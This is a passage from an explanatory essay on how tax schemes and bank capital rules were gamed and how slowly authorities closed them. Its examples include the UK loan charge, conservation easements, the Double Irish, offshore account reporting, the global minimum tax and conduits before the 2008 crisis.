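Parliament approved a blunter measure, the loan charge, that November. It took effect on 5 April 2019, according to ICAEW's *Budget* (2025). The charge treated all outstanding loans from the years it covered as income received in a single year. Someone who had borrowed £10,000 a year for eight years had an extra £80,000 of taxable income, some of it taxed at a higher rate than they would have paid at the time. The original charge reached back to 1999. After a review in 2019, the government limited it to loans made since December 2010 and let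 people spread the income over three years.

Many of the people who owed the money were not rich, including nurses, social workers and supply teachers. Some had joined a scheme because an agency or accountant recommended it. They had often spent the money years before, and the promoters had kept their fees. HMRC has referred the suicides of ten people who faced the charge to the police complaints watchdog. Defenders of the charge reply that colleagues doing the same jobs had paid their tax in full throughout. But HMRC's delay made the harm worse, because a bill after one year would have been an eighth of the size and might have warned the contractor off the scheme.

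HMRC has agreed settlements worth more than £3 billion over these schemes since 2016, most of it with employers. About 32,000 people still had unsettled liabilities in November 2025, when the government published a review by Ray McCann, a former HMRC official. The new terms cut what they owe by "at least 50%", according to Computer Weekly. According to HMRC's *Loan charge review* (2025), the government accepted all but one of McCann's recommendations and will also write off £5,000 of each person's liability. Under Ross Martin's timetable, HMRC began explaining the offer to individuals in spring 2026 and should finish contacting everyone by the end of the 2027–28 tax year, nine years after the charge took effect.

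People who had already settled in full get nothing from this, and some accuse the government of betraying them. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG, 2026), a charity initiative that speaks for taxpayers who cannot afford advice, asked the government to extend the terms to those who had settled. When an MP made the same request in March 2026, the minister Dan Tomlinson answered that the government had commissioned the review for people who had not settled, and that affordability was a key barrier for them (Parallel Parliament, *Independent Review of the Loan Charge*, 2026).

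The IRS had taken the opposite approach to Son of BOSS. In *Strong Response to "Son of Boss" Settlement Initiative* (2004), its chief counsel said that people who went to court would not get a better deal. But Son of BOSS investors typically paid almost $1 million each, and the IRS commissioner said some had sold villas or yachts to raise the money. HMRC could not collect sums that large from supply teachers. An authority that waits so long must either ruin some of the people who still owe tax or be unfair to those who paid early, and after 2019 the British government did some of both.

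### Conservation easements

American landowners can deduct the value they give up when they grant a conservation easement, a promise to a conservation charity or public body never to build on their land. A farmer whose land would fetch $1 million from a developer but only $400,000 as farmland can deduct $600,000.

Promoters turned this deduction into a scheme by inflating the appraisals. They formed partnerships to buy cheap rural land, sold shares to high earners, and hired appraisers to say the land could have held a resort or a housing estate. Each partnership then gave up its right to build one, and the investors divided the deduction. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020), drawing on a Senate investigation, reported valuations of more than 250 times what the owners had paid a few years earlier. The Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, describes promoters who promised two dollars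 off an investor's tax bill for every dollar paid in. EcoVest Capital, one of the largest promoters, included a tax savings calculator in its pitch.

In December 2016 the IRS listed syndicated conservation easements as tax avoidance whenever the promised deduction was at least two and a half times the investment, so investors and promoters had to report them. The IRS estimated that these deals produced $26.8 billion of deductions between 2010 and 2017 and cost $10.6 billion in tax.

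The deals continued after the IRS listed them. Accounting Today's *Fans of tax breaks on green land fight congressional curb* reports, citing the Land Trust Alliance, which represents conservation charities, that 296 partnerships claimed $9.2 billion in deductions in 2018, while all other landowners together claimed about $1 billion a year. If each dollar deducted cost the government as much as before, the 2018 deals cost it about $3.6 billion, nearly three times the yearly average for 2010–2017. The Justice Department sued EcoVest and others over deductions of about $3 billion, and the IRS won a series of cases. But Bloomberg Tax's *Senate Probe Boosts Effort to Rein in Land Tax Shelters* reported in 2020 that promoters were still selling the deals.

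The listing only required people to report a deal, and the IRS still had to contest each appraisal separately, often with expert witnesses on both sides. In November 2022 the Tax Court set the listing aside because the IRS had not asked for public comments before issuing it. Congress closed the scheme the next month. A partnership now generally loses the whole deduction if it claims more than two and a half times what its partners put in, unless the partners have held the land for at least three years or are members of one family. Under the cap, an examiner can reject most of these deals without arguing about the value of a hypothetical resort. Members of Congress had introduced a bill with the same limit in 2017, and the industry had lobbied against it for five years. In 2024 a judge sentenced two promoters to more than twenty years in prison each. The IRS is still litigating and settling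 old cases and has published no total for the tax recovered.

### The two parts of the lag

The table also includes Germany's cum-ex trades, in which banks and funds moved shares around the dividend date so that more than one party could claim a refund of a tax paid only once. Most of the dates are approximate because the start of a scheme is rarely recorded.

| Scheme | First used | Authority knew | Effectively shut | Years to notice | Years from notice to closure | Estimated loss | Recovered |
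|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the harbour, Australia | about 1972 | about 1974 (Sutton: 1980) | 1980 | about 2 (Sutton: 8) | about 6 (Sutton: under 1) | A$0.5–1 billion | Part, from former owners; no agreed total |
| Individual shelters, US | 1960s | by 1969 | 1986, phased in to 1990 | under 10 | 17 | Tens of billions of dollars; no agreed total | No total |
| Son of BOSS, US | early 1999 | by August 2000 | Most sales ended by 2001 | up to 1.5 | under 1 for most sales; 4 to 5 for most of the money | Over $6 billion in tax | About $4 billion, including interest and penalties |
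| Disguised-remuneration loans, UK | about 1999 | by 2004 | Still open in newer forms | up to 5 | 22 so far | No agreed total | Over £3 billion in settlements |
| Conservation easements, US | about 2010 | by December 2016 | December 2022 | up to 7 | 6 | $10.6 billion for 2010–2017, and more later | No total |
| Cum-ex trades, Germany | about 2001 | 2002 | 2012 | about 1 | about 9 | About €10 billion; over €30 billion with related trades | Roughly €3 billion |

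Authorities clearly took longer to close the American shelters, the British loans and the German trades after noticing them than to notice them in the first place. The same is true of the Australian companies if the Perth files count as notice. For easements the two periods look about equal, but the IRS must have known something before it listed the deals, so it probably noticed them sooner than the table shows. Son of BOSS is the exception if only sales count.

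In most of these cases, officials knew about the scheme for years before anyone stopped it. Better detection would have saved little in Germany, where a banking association described the problem to the finance ministry nine years before the government fixed it. More audits alone would probably not have ended the American shelters, because the deductions were largely legal. Legislators and courts caused at least as much of the delay as the tax authorities did.

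None of these losses came close to threatening a state. Son of BOSS cost about 0.3 per cent of one year's federal revenue. Easements cost about 0.1 per cent of federal income tax in a typical year before 2018. The American shelters of the early 1980s were the most serious, at perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of income tax, and they were growing quickly when Congress acted. The losses in the table therefore fit the view that gaming is limited, but the time taken to shut the schemes fits it less well, since four of the six ran for more than a decade.

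### Schemes that nobody found

The table makes the authorities look faster and more successful than they were, because it cannot include schemes that no authority ever found. For those schemes, the lag has no end and the recovery is zero. Tax officials have long known how little they can see. When an MP asked in 1981 how much tax Britain was losing to avoidance and evasion, the minister Peter Rees answered that no reliable estimate was possible, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament.

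The Son of BOSS settlement gives a rough estimate of how many users stayed hidden after the IRS had found the scheme. By July 2004 more than 1,500 people had applied to settle, including more than 300 the IRS had not known about. About 85 per cent of the people it did know about had applied. If the other 1,200 applicants made up that 85 per cent, the IRS had known of about 1,400 users.

If users the IRS had not found were as willing to come forward as those it had found, there were about 350 of them, and about 50 stayed hidden. But they had much less reason to confess. If only a quarter did, there were 1,200 of them and 900 stayed hidden, most of whom would probably have escaped once the time limit passed. The IRS said in March 2005 that just over 1,800 people had taken part and that it knew who the others were. A year later TIGTA reported that the IRS did not know how many people had taken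 part. TIGTA also cited an estimate that all abusive shelters had cost the federal government $85 billion, so the most famous shelter of its time accounted for only about 7 per cent of the estimated loss.

The choice of cases also biases the table in the other direction. These six schemes are famous because they were large and lasted long, while nobody writes histories of the many small schemes that governments close quickly, like the British property scheme that ministers stopped in eight days. The six cases give a fair idea of how bad things get when a scheme succeeds and the authorities eventually find it, but they can't give the average lag.

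Total losses from undiscovered schemes are limited, because a large enough loss would eventually show up as falling revenue, however well each scheme was hidden. But the limit is loose, since forecasts of American federal revenue often miss by several per cent over a year or two. Ten undiscovered schemes the size of Son of BOSS could run at once without anyone noticing the shortfall.

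## When a loophole is closed, does the gaming stop or move?

After a 2011 law targeted loan schemes, British promoters created new versions of them. The economist Edward Kane studied this cycle of closure and replacement in banking and called it the "regulatory dialectic".

In tax, the best measurements of whether gaming stops or moves come from two international campaigns. Governments largely ended secret foreign bank accounts, and most of the money does not seem to have moved to a new hiding place. They also tried to stop multinational companies from moving profits to low-tax countries, but in 2022 companies were still moving about the same share of their foreign profits as in 2015.

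### How governments ended most bank secrecy

In 2005 a French surgeon with €1 million in a Swiss bank owed French tax on the interest, but the French tax office was unlikely to learn about the account because offshore banks answered questions only about specific people whom a foreign authority already suspected. In the EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024*, Alstadsæter, Godar and colleagues (2023) estimate that around 2007 owners hid 90 to 95 per cent of offshore financial wealth from their tax authorities. In Scandinavia, where researchers could match leaked bank records to tax returns, the richest 0.01 per cent of households owned about half of the offshore wealth.

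The United States acted first with the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which Congress passed in 2010 and which took effect in 2014. It requires banks everywhere to report the accounts of American citizens or face penalties. More than 100 other countries followed from 2017 with the OECD's Common Reporting Standard. Each bank works out where its customers live for tax purposes and sends their details and balances once a year to its own tax authority, which forwards them to the customers' home countries. A French official can then compare a French taxpayer's Swiss account with his tax return without having suspected him of anything. This is third-party reporting, in which the information comes from someone other than the taxpayer, as it does when employers report wages.

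Hiding an account is evasion, which is much easier to ban than avoidance. A taxpayer either declared the account or didn't, and a barrister's opinion can't change that.

### How much money is still hidden?

To estimate how much evasion remains, the Observatory needed to know how much wealth people hold offshore and how much of it they leave untaxed. It estimated the total from a gap in the world's investment statistics. If a French surgeon holds American shares through a Swiss bank, American statisticians record that a foreigner owns them. Swiss statisticians don't record the shares because they don't belong to a Swiss resident, and French statisticians don't because they don't know about them. The world's recorded liabilities to foreigners therefore exceed its recorded foreign assets, and the gap gives a rough estimate of the wealth held this way. For 2022 the estimate is $12 trillion, or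 12 per cent of world GDP.

The untaxed share comes from Danish data. Researchers working with the Danish tax authority looked for people who moved money to or from the same foreign account they owned in two successive years. These people must have had the account at the end of the first year, so the foreign bank should have reported it. Denmark received no report in about 30 per cent of cases.

The Observatory then assumed that banks fail to report 30 per cent of offshore wealth worldwide, and calculated how much goes untaxed in three scenarios. If owners evade tax on half of the unreported wealth, 15 per cent of all offshore wealth goes untaxed. If they evade tax on 90 per cent of it, as most owners did before the exchange began, the figure is 27 per cent. If they evade tax on all of it, and also on a tenth of the wealth that banks do report, the figure is 37 per cent. The Observatory based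 its headline, that offshore evasion fell about threefold in less than ten years, on the middle scenario. Even in the worst scenario, evasion fell by more than half.

Evasion has probably fallen less in countries with weaker tax offices than Denmark's. Tax authorities have to match each foreign record to one of their own taxpayers before they can use it, and in 2021 they matched 81 per cent of records on average. Norway, whose tax system is highly digital, matched 90 per cent.

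A later study at least supports the 30 per cent figure. The Observatory's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (Chilashvili, Parrinello and colleagues, 2025) summarises the study, which used exchange records from 16 countries and found that banks in financial centres had reported at least 30 per cent less household wealth than the Observatory had estimated. Banks may have under-reported, as the Danish data suggest, but the Observatory may also have overestimated offshore wealth, in which case less remains hidden than it thought.

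### Where the hidden money went

Household wealth offshore has stayed at roughly 10 per cent of world GDP since 2001, with no clear fall after countries began exchanging bank account information. Most owners therefore seem to have kept their accounts and started paying tax on them, though rising share prices in 2020 and 2021 could be hiding some withdrawals.

Some of the money did move. The exchange covers financial assets but not houses, and *Avoiding Transparency through Offshore Real Estate* (Jeanne Bomare and Ségal Le Guern Herry, 2022) found that owners based in tax havens bought more property in England and Wales after the exchange began. By a rough calculation, about a quarter of the financial wealth that left the havens may have gone into property, though the wealth that left was probably a small part of the total held there.

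Leaked records from Dubai show how easily owners can hide property from tax authorities. Foreigners owned $136 billion of property there in 2020, and only 66 of the 227 Norwegian taxpayers among them had declared theirs for Norway's wealth tax. But the records cover a single year, so they don't show whether the others had previously hidden the same money in a bank.

Other owners used gaps in the exchange itself. A rich client can set up his own private bank, which is then responsible for reporting on him. He can buy citizenship or residence in a country that has chosen not to receive records. Or he can move the money to the United States, which has never joined the Common Reporting Standard. Some deposits moved there from tax havens after 2017. When Argentina offered an amnesty in 2016, before the exchange had properly started, 45 per cent of the foreign bank deposits declared were in the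 United States.

### The Double Irish

American software and drug companies in particular shifted profits through an arrangement called the Double Irish, which relied on royalties between their own subsidiaries.

Suppose an American company writes a program that brings in $100 million a year from European customers. The company owns two Irish subsidiaries, Harp and Emerald. Emerald holds the right to sell the program outside the United States, and Harp does the selling. Harp takes in the $100 million, spends $10 million on selling costs and pays Emerald a royalty of $85 million. Harp has $5 million left and pays Irish tax on it at 12.5 per cent, or $625,000.

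Emerald paid no tax. It was registered in Ireland, but its directors ran it from Bermuda, which had no tax on profits. Before 2015 Ireland treated such a company as resident where its directors managed it, which for Emerald was Bermuda. The United States went by the place of registration, so it counted Emerald as Irish, and before 2018 it taxed foreign profits only when a group brought them home. The group therefore paid $625,000 in tax on a profit of $90 million, or 0.7 per cent. If the American parent had earned the same profit directly, it would have owed $31.5 million at the 35 per cent rate then in force.

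American law helped in two more ways. The United States would normally have taxed some of Emerald's income from dealing with Harp at once, but from 1997 a company could tick a box on a form to have the two treated as one for American tax, which then ignored the payments between them. The parent also had to get the rights to the program into Emerald cheaply, which it did by agreeing that Emerald would pay part of the development costs, at a price that tax officials found hard to dispute because nobody knew what an unfinished program was worth.

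*The Effect of the Closure of the Double Irish Arrangement* (Samarakoon, 2023) uses confidential American tax returns to identify 134 groups that probably had a Double Irish in 2014. These groups moved $1.2 trillion to $1.4 trillion of profit through it between 1998 and 2018. In practice, companies like Emerald paid 2 to 5 per cent tax.

### What happened when Ireland closed it

In October 2014 the Irish finance minister announced that every company registered in Ireland would have to be resident there for tax. The rule applied to new companies from January 2015, but companies already using the structure had until 2020. Samarakoon compared the 134 groups with 268 similar multinationals without the structure, to separate the effect of the closure from that of the 2017 American tax reform. She tracked the royalties that each group reported in the United States, since most of the programs and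 drugs came from American laboratories.

The groups did almost nothing for five years, until the last possible moment, and in 2020 their American royalties rose by $59 billion. On average each group reported $609 million more than expected from the comparison groups, but a few very large companies accounted for most of this. The $59 billion equalled 31 to 38 per cent of the profit in the structure in 2018, so 62 to 69 per cent was still abroad.

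That figure covers only the first year, and later data suggest that the closure had a larger effect. Coffey (2022) reported in his *Opening Statement* to members of the European Parliament that royalties from Ireland to the United States averaged €8 billion a year before 2020, then rose to €53 billion in 2020 and €90 billion in 2021. By 2021, about four-fifths of all royalties leaving Ireland went to the United States, whereas most had previously gone to places like Bermuda and the Cayman Islands. If royalties to Samarakoon's groups grew at the same rate, they reached about $100 billion in 2021, or between 53 and 64 per cent of the 2018 profit.

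Much of the rest probably stayed in Ireland. In 2016 the Irish government had introduced a special tax rate of 6.25 per cent on income from patents and software, and companies could also deduct the cost of intellectual property bought from their own subsidiaries. Irish corporation tax receipts per inhabitant rose almost fivefold after inflation between 2014 and 2022, and Alstadsæter and colleagues think much of the increase came from profits that multinationals moved into the country.

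So the profits moved, but the companies paid more tax on them. In the example, the tax on the $90 million would be $5.6 million at the special Irish rate, $11.3 million at the ordinary Irish rate and up to $18.9 million in the United States, before any deductions. All are far more than $625,000. Germany and France, where many of the customers live, gained almost nothing from the change. Coffey does not consider this a failure, because most of the research behind the programs took place in the United States, and he thinks the profits now appear closer to where companies do the work.

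### Profit shifting as a whole

The Observatory estimates total profit shifting by comparing foreign companies in a tax haven with local ones. In Ireland, foreign companies report nearly €6 of profit for every €1 they pay in wages, while local companies report about 50 cents. If a foreign company pays €10 million in wages and reports €60 million in profit, the Observatory counts about €55 million as shifted, because a local company with the same wages would report about €5 million. Foreign companies in Ireland include software and drug makers, which might be unusually profitable anywhere, but adjusting for industry changes the result very little.

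| | 2015 | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profits shifted to tax havens | $616 billion | $807 billion | $718 billion | $996 billion |
| Share of all profits made outside the home country | 36% | 34% | 37% | 35% |
| The same share for American groups | 46% | 50% | 51% | 46% |

The share of profits that companies shift barely changed after two large reforms. In 2015 the OECD launched a project against "base erosion and profit shifting", and in 2017 the United States cut its main corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 per cent and put a minimum tax on foreign profits. *Did the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act Reduce Profit Shifting* (2025), by Javier Garcia-Bernardo, Petr Janský and Gabriel Zucman, found a small return of profits to the United States after the 2017 reform. Six companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nike, brought back enough intellectual property to cut the foreign share of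 their earnings by more than 20 percentage points each.

The table is weaker evidence of failure than it looks. The Observatory had no full data on non-American companies for 2021 and 2022, so it assumed that their share had stayed at its 2020 level. The share for American groups, which does rest on new data for those years, fell by five points after 2020, as expected after the Double Irish closed, but this only returned it to its 2015 level. Companies might also have shifted more without the reforms, since American groups had gone from shifting almost none of their foreign profits in the late 1970s to about half by the mid-2010s.

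Those forty years of growth fit the view that gaming is only delayed, but the share has been level since 2015, which fits the view that it is limited. Governments lose about 10 per cent of the world's corporation tax. Rich countries raise only about an eighth of their revenue from corporation tax, so if they lose it at the same rate, they lose a little over 1 per cent of all their tax.

### The global minimum tax

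In October 2021 almost 140 countries and territories agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits in every country. Suppose a group earns $100 million in a haven that taxes it at 5 per cent. It owes a further $10 million, which the haven can collect. If the haven doesn't, the country where the group has its headquarters can, and failing that, the other countries where the group operates can. Officials don't have to prove that any royalty was too high, and a haven that keeps taxing the group at only 5 per cent gives up $10 million that another government can collect.

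However, negotiators weakened the design before it took effect. A group may leave out of the calculation 8 per cent of the value of its buildings and equipment in the country and 10 per cent of its payroll there, though both rates fall to 5 per cent over ten years. If the group in the example has a $200 million factory and pays $50 million in wages, it leaves out $21 million of profit and owes $7.9 million instead of $10 million. A subsidiary with no property or staff leaves out nothing. The tax therefore still discourages companies from shifting profits on paper, but the exemption rewards them for moving real factories to low-tax countries. Governments may also return money to companies through certain tax credits, which the rules treat more leniently than a low tax rate. The Observatory calculated in 2023 that the exemptions, including one for American groups, had cut the expected revenue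 from about 9 per cent of global corporation tax to less than 5 per cent.

The exemption for American groups was temporary at first, but in 2026 it became a lasting part of the system. The United States never adopted the minimum tax, and in 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied it to American companies. The G7 governments then agreed to exempt groups with American parents, and a wider group of countries at the OECD approved the details in January 2026. The agreement generally treats America's own tax on foreign profits as an adequate substitute (Armitage and Perez 2026, in *Financier Worldwide Indepth Features Global Tax 2026*). American groups still have to pay any top-up tax that a haven itself charges.

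The American tax is weaker mainly because it averages profits across countries. Suppose an American group earns $100 million in Germany, where it pays $30 million in tax, and $100 million on an island where it pays none. Under the global rules, it would owe $15 million on the island profit. Under the American rules, it owes roughly 14 per cent of the combined $200 million, or $28 million. The $30 million it paid in Germany already covers that, so it owes nothing more.

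Even so, American groups have much less reason to shift profits abroad than they used to. Before 2018, as Armitage and Perez note, profits were taxed at 35 per cent at home and could go untaxed abroad. The rates are now 21 per cent at home and generally at least 14 per cent abroad.

More than 60 countries had adopted the minimum tax by August 2026, according to *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026), a guide from GGI, an alliance of advisory firms. GGI says that simply looking for the lowest rate no longer works well, and advises clients to compare countries by the credits they offer and by how much income a company could exempt by having real staff and equipment there. Some of the gaming is therefore already moving to the exemptions.

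Governments have looked for gaps too. A country could, for example, charge a tax only to companies that would otherwise owe the minimum tax somewhere else, keeping the money for itself without raising taxes on anyone else. Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance, Updated GIR And Framework* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the OECD ruled that such taxes will generally not count towards the 15 per cent. So far each country has judged for itself whether its law follows the rules, and reviews by other countries have not yet begun. The Observatory's estimates end in 2022, two years before the first countries applied the minimum tax, so they can't show whether it works.

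### Why the accounts closed and the profits moved

Two earlier attempts to end bank secrecy suggest that coverage matters a great deal. In 2005 the European Union began taxing the interest that its residents earned in tax havens, but the law exempted accounts in a company's name, so Europeans moved their accounts into shell companies. From 2009, under pressure from the G20, havens signed treaties to share information with individual countries. Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman, in *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (2014), found that evaders mostly moved their deposits to havens that had no treaty with their home country, rather than bring the money home. The later exchange dealt with the same offence and many of the same banks. The main difference was that it covered almost every major haven at once and looked through many shell companies to their owners.

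Information from third parties also helped, but it works best when the facts alone are enough to determine the tax owed. Since 2016 large multinationals have had to tell tax authorities how much profit they make and how many people they employ in each country. According to these reports, multinationals made $18 million of profit per employee in the British Virgin Islands in 2018. Officials still have to show that a particular royalty or loan was mispriced, and the company can hire excellent lawyers to argue that it wasn't. European banks have had to publish such figures since 2014, and they booked about 30 per cent of their foreign profits in tax havens every year until 2020. The share seems to have dropped in 2021 and 2022, but it is too early to call that a trend.

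These causes are harder to separate from what governments wanted, because the United States was on opposite sides in the two cases. It wanted to find its citizens' hidden accounts, and it could threaten foreign banks that refused to help. But some American policymakers had tolerated profit shifting for years, on the theory that profits that escaped foreign tax would eventually be taxed in the United States. When other countries agreed on a minimum rate, the United States used its power to get an exemption. It has also cut the IRS workforce by 27 per cent, from 102,101 in January 2025 to 74,465 that December.

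European governments do not consistently favour closing loopholes either. Pinner (2026), in *EU Tax Reporting Break Would Send 'Worst Signal,' Panel Told*, reports on a proposal to excuse multinationals that fall under the minimum tax from reporting potentially harmful cross-border arrangements to EU tax authorities. The lawmaker leading the European Parliament committee's discussions opposes it. Chilashvili and colleagues report that the effective tax rate of multinationals in the EU fell by 2.7 percentage points between 2014 and 2022. Lower headline rates account for 0.9 points and narrower definitions of taxable profit for another 0.6. Governments chose both, so closing loopholes would not recover that revenue.

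## Why did the checks on banks fail in 2008, and have the repairs held?

Edward Kane's regulatory dialectic describes, among other things, what happened to the cap that American law placed on deposit interest from 1933. When inflation pushed market rates far above the cap in the 1970s, banks gave new depositors toasters and took large deposits through their London branches, where the cap did not apply. Investment firms sold money market funds, which lent savers' money for short periods at market rates. These funds grew from about $4 billion in 1977 to over $200 billion in 1982, and by then Congress had voted to phase out the cap.

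*Loose Ends in Capital Regulation* (Kane, 2011) describes this sequence in Hegel's terms. The rule is the thesis, avoidance and lobbying are the antithesis, and the new rule that follows is the synthesis, which banks then start to avoid. Like the cat-and-mouse game over tax schemes, this cycle is consistent with both views of where gaming leads. Kane's more worrying claim, in *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, is that bankers adapt faster than their regulators, and that the difference grows when the economy changes quickly, because banks then respond sooner and agencies later. In the model of the standing loss, that would mean more new schemes each year and a longer lag for each.

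### How banks cut the capital they needed

A bank's capital is mostly its shareholders' money, which takes the first losses. Shareholders would often rather put up less of it, because a profit of $1 on $100 of loans is a return of 12.5 per cent on capital of $8 but 50 per cent on capital of $2. Creditors worry less than they should about a bank with so little capital, because governments insure most deposits and have rescued large banks.

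In 1988 regulators from the main industrial countries agreed on a common minimum for bank capital, which became known as Basel I. *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (Basle Committee on Banking Supervision, 1988) required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8 per cent of their assets, after weighting each asset for risk. The main weights were 0 per cent for government debt, 50 per cent for home mortgages and 100 per cent for company loans (Euromoney, *Basel I*). A bank therefore needed $8 million of capital for $100 million of company loans, but $4 million for the same amount of mortgages.

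A loan to a company close to bankruptcy needed the same capital as a loan to a very safe one, so a bank could take more risk without raising more capital. Securitization made this much easier. A bank pools loans and sells investors claims on the pool in layers called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the top one loses money only after the others have lost everything. The Baseline Scenario's *Regulatory Capital Arbitrage for Beginners* (2009) explains that securitization alone could sometimes halve a bank's capital requirement, and that the bank could keep the tranches whose capital requirements most understated their risk.

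The four federal agencies that then regulated American banks changed the weights in *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2001). From 2002 the weight of a tranche depended on its grade from a credit rating agency, a private firm that judges how likely borrowers are to repay. The weight was 20 per cent for a tranche rated AAA or AA and 100 per cent for one rated BBB. A bank that sold $100 million of its own mortgages and bought $100 million of AAA securities made from other banks' mortgages cut its capital requirement from $4 million to $1.6 million.

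The largest saving came from conduits. A conduit is a company that a bank sets up to buy loans and securities with money borrowed from investors for about a month or less. It repays old debt by selling new debt, so the bank promises to supply cash if investors stop buying. Regulators required full capital for a promise to cover the conduit's losses, but none for a promise to supply cash that lasted less than a year. In *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2004), the same four agencies decided to require capital for a tenth of the cash promised for less than a year.

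| What the bank stands behind ($100 million) | Calculation | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| Company loans on its own books | 100% × 8% | $8 million |
| Home mortgages on its own books | 50% × 8% | $4 million |
| AAA securities on its own books, from 2002 | 20% × 8% | $1.6 million |
| Company loans in a conduit, before September 2004 | none | $0 |
| Company loans in a conduit, from September 2004 | 10% × 100% × 8% | $0.8 million |
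| AAA securities in a conduit, from September 2004 | 10% × 20% × 8% | $0.16 million |

The agencies had first proposed to count a fifth of the amount. Seven organisations commented that this was too high, and one warned that it would put American banks at a disadvantage against foreign ones. The agencies generally agreed and halved it. The 2004 rule also let banks leave many conduits out when they calculated their risk-based capital. American accounting standard-setters had made banks bring those conduits back onto their balance sheets in response to the 2001 collapse of the energy company Enron, which had hidden debts in similar vehicles.

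### Who bore the losses

Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, studied the conduits that the rating agency Moody's covered. In July 2007 conduits owed investors $1.3 trillion, more than the market in short-term US government debt. Banks had promised cash only for assets that were not in default, but they measured default with slow-moving indicators, such as the share of borrowers behind on their payments. The conduits' debt fell due within days or weeks, so investors could almost always get their money back before the assets officially defaulted.

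American banks also had to meet a leverage ratio, a minimum of capital against everything on the balance sheet, whatever its risk weight. They avoided it with "expected loss notes". The accounting rules put a conduit on the books of whoever bore most of its expected losses. Since lenders expected hardly any losses, a bank could sell that share to an outsider for about 0.1 per cent of the conduit's assets. The bank still bore nearly all the risk of a disaster, but the conduit stayed off its balance sheet. Citigroup used such notes to keep most of its $93 billion of conduit assets off its books.

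On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value their American mortgage securities. Within a day, the extra interest that conduits paid to borrow overnight rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. By December investors had withdrawn more than a third of their money from the conduits, and the banks had to keep their promises.

Investors who held 97.5 per cent of the conduits' debt were repaid in full, and nobody with a bank's promise of cash lost anything. Acharya and colleagues estimate that the banks and other firms behind the conduits lost $68 billion if the assets fell 5 per cent in value, and $204 billion if they fell 15 per cent. Commercial banks bore about three-quarters of these losses. The researchers call the estimates "only suggestive", because nobody published actual losses. Citigroup's conduits were about as large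 as its core capital, and the Dutch bank ABN Amro's were more than twice as large as its own.

The evidence that banks built conduits to avoid capital rules is strong. Banks with less capital relative to their total assets sponsored more of the conduits that reduced their capital requirements, but no more of the conduits that didn't. Banks earned about 0.1 per cent a year on conduits, while holding full capital would have cost them about 0.4 per cent, so conduits would have lost money without the loophole. Spain and Portugal required the same capital for assets in a conduit as for assets on the balance sheet, and their banks sponsored no conduits.

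But closing this loophole was not enough to prevent a crisis in Spain. Savings banks there lent heavily to property developers on their own books, and in 2012 the government borrowed about €41 billion from its European partners to rescue them.

### Why ratings, models, auditors and supervisors failed together

Banks pay the agencies that rate their securities. Some organisations that commented on the 2001 rule warned that this was a conflict of interest, and that ratings might not be reliable enough for setting capital requirements. The regulators replied that investors' reliance on ratings disciplined the agencies. But investors relied on ratings partly because regulations required them to. Money market funds, for example, could buy only highly rated debt.

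The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, set up by Congress, reported in 2011 that Moody's had downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it rated AAA in 2006. John Griffin and Dragon Tang, in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), studied 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), securities made by pooling other securities or loans. They found that a leading agency often rated a larger share of a CDO AAA than its own model justified, and that the CDOs whose AAA share was raised most were later downgraded more severely.

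Banks' internal models had similar problems. UBS, the largest Swiss bank, told its shareholders in 2008 that it had insured the first 2 to 4 per cent of losses on many of its AAA mortgage positions and then treated those positions as fully insured. They added nothing to its main daily measure of risk, but losses on them made up a large part of the $18.7 billion that UBS lost on American mortgages in 2007.

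The best evidence that banks chose favourable models comes from Germany, where from 2007 large banks could use their own estimates of default to set their capital requirements. Supervisors approved the models gradually, so a company could have loans from two banks at the same time, with only one bank's estimate affecting that bank's capital requirement. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares such banks' estimates of how likely the same company was to default within a year, and finds that the estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 per cent lower. Banks charged at least as much interest on these loans, so they probably knew that the loans were no safer. If banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent, more capital for the loans covered by their own estimates.

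The German data run to 2012, so they show how banks use such discretion but provide little evidence about the years before the crisis. Honest error could also explain why risk estimates were too low on average, but not why the bias was largest at the banks that gained most from it. Behn and colleagues found that banks had not lowered their estimates for existing borrowers when the rule changed. The bias was largest in new loans, which suggests that the rule encouraged banks to lend to borrowers whose risk the models underestimated.

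Auditors checked whether a bank followed the accounting rules, and a bank could follow them and still mislead investors. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, raised cash at the end of each quarter by handing over securities and agreeing to buy them back a few days later. Such a deal is normally recorded as a loan, but Lehman recorded a sale because it handed over $105 of securities for every $100 of cash. Anton Valukas, who investigated the bankruptcy for the court, reported in 2010 that this removed about $50 billion from Lehman's balance sheet in the middle of 2008. Lehman could not find an American law firm to approve the treatment, so it relied on an English one. Its auditor, Ernst & Young, did not object. Ernst & Young denied wrongdoing and later paid $10 million to settle a lawsuit by New York State.

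Supervisors could overrule all of these people but often shared their beliefs. In the 2004 rule, the agencies wrote that banks "generally face limited risk exposure" to their conduits. Some supervisors also had reasons to be lenient. Countrywide, then America's largest mortgage lender, changed its legal form in March 2007 to come under the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency and was funded by fees from the firms it supervised. Kane (2008), in *Regulation and Supervision*, blames politics for such conflicts. Governments guarantee banks' debts and also want banks to lend to favoured borrowers, so supervisors get little support when they try to stop risky lending.

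Each check relied on the others. Supervisors accepted low capital because of the ratings and models, investors trusted the ratings partly because supervisors did, and auditors confirmed that the accounts followed the rules. Nearly everyone also assumed that house prices would not fall across the whole country at once. When prices did, every check failed for the same reason, so the four gave much less protection than they appeared to.

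### How much of the crisis was gaming?

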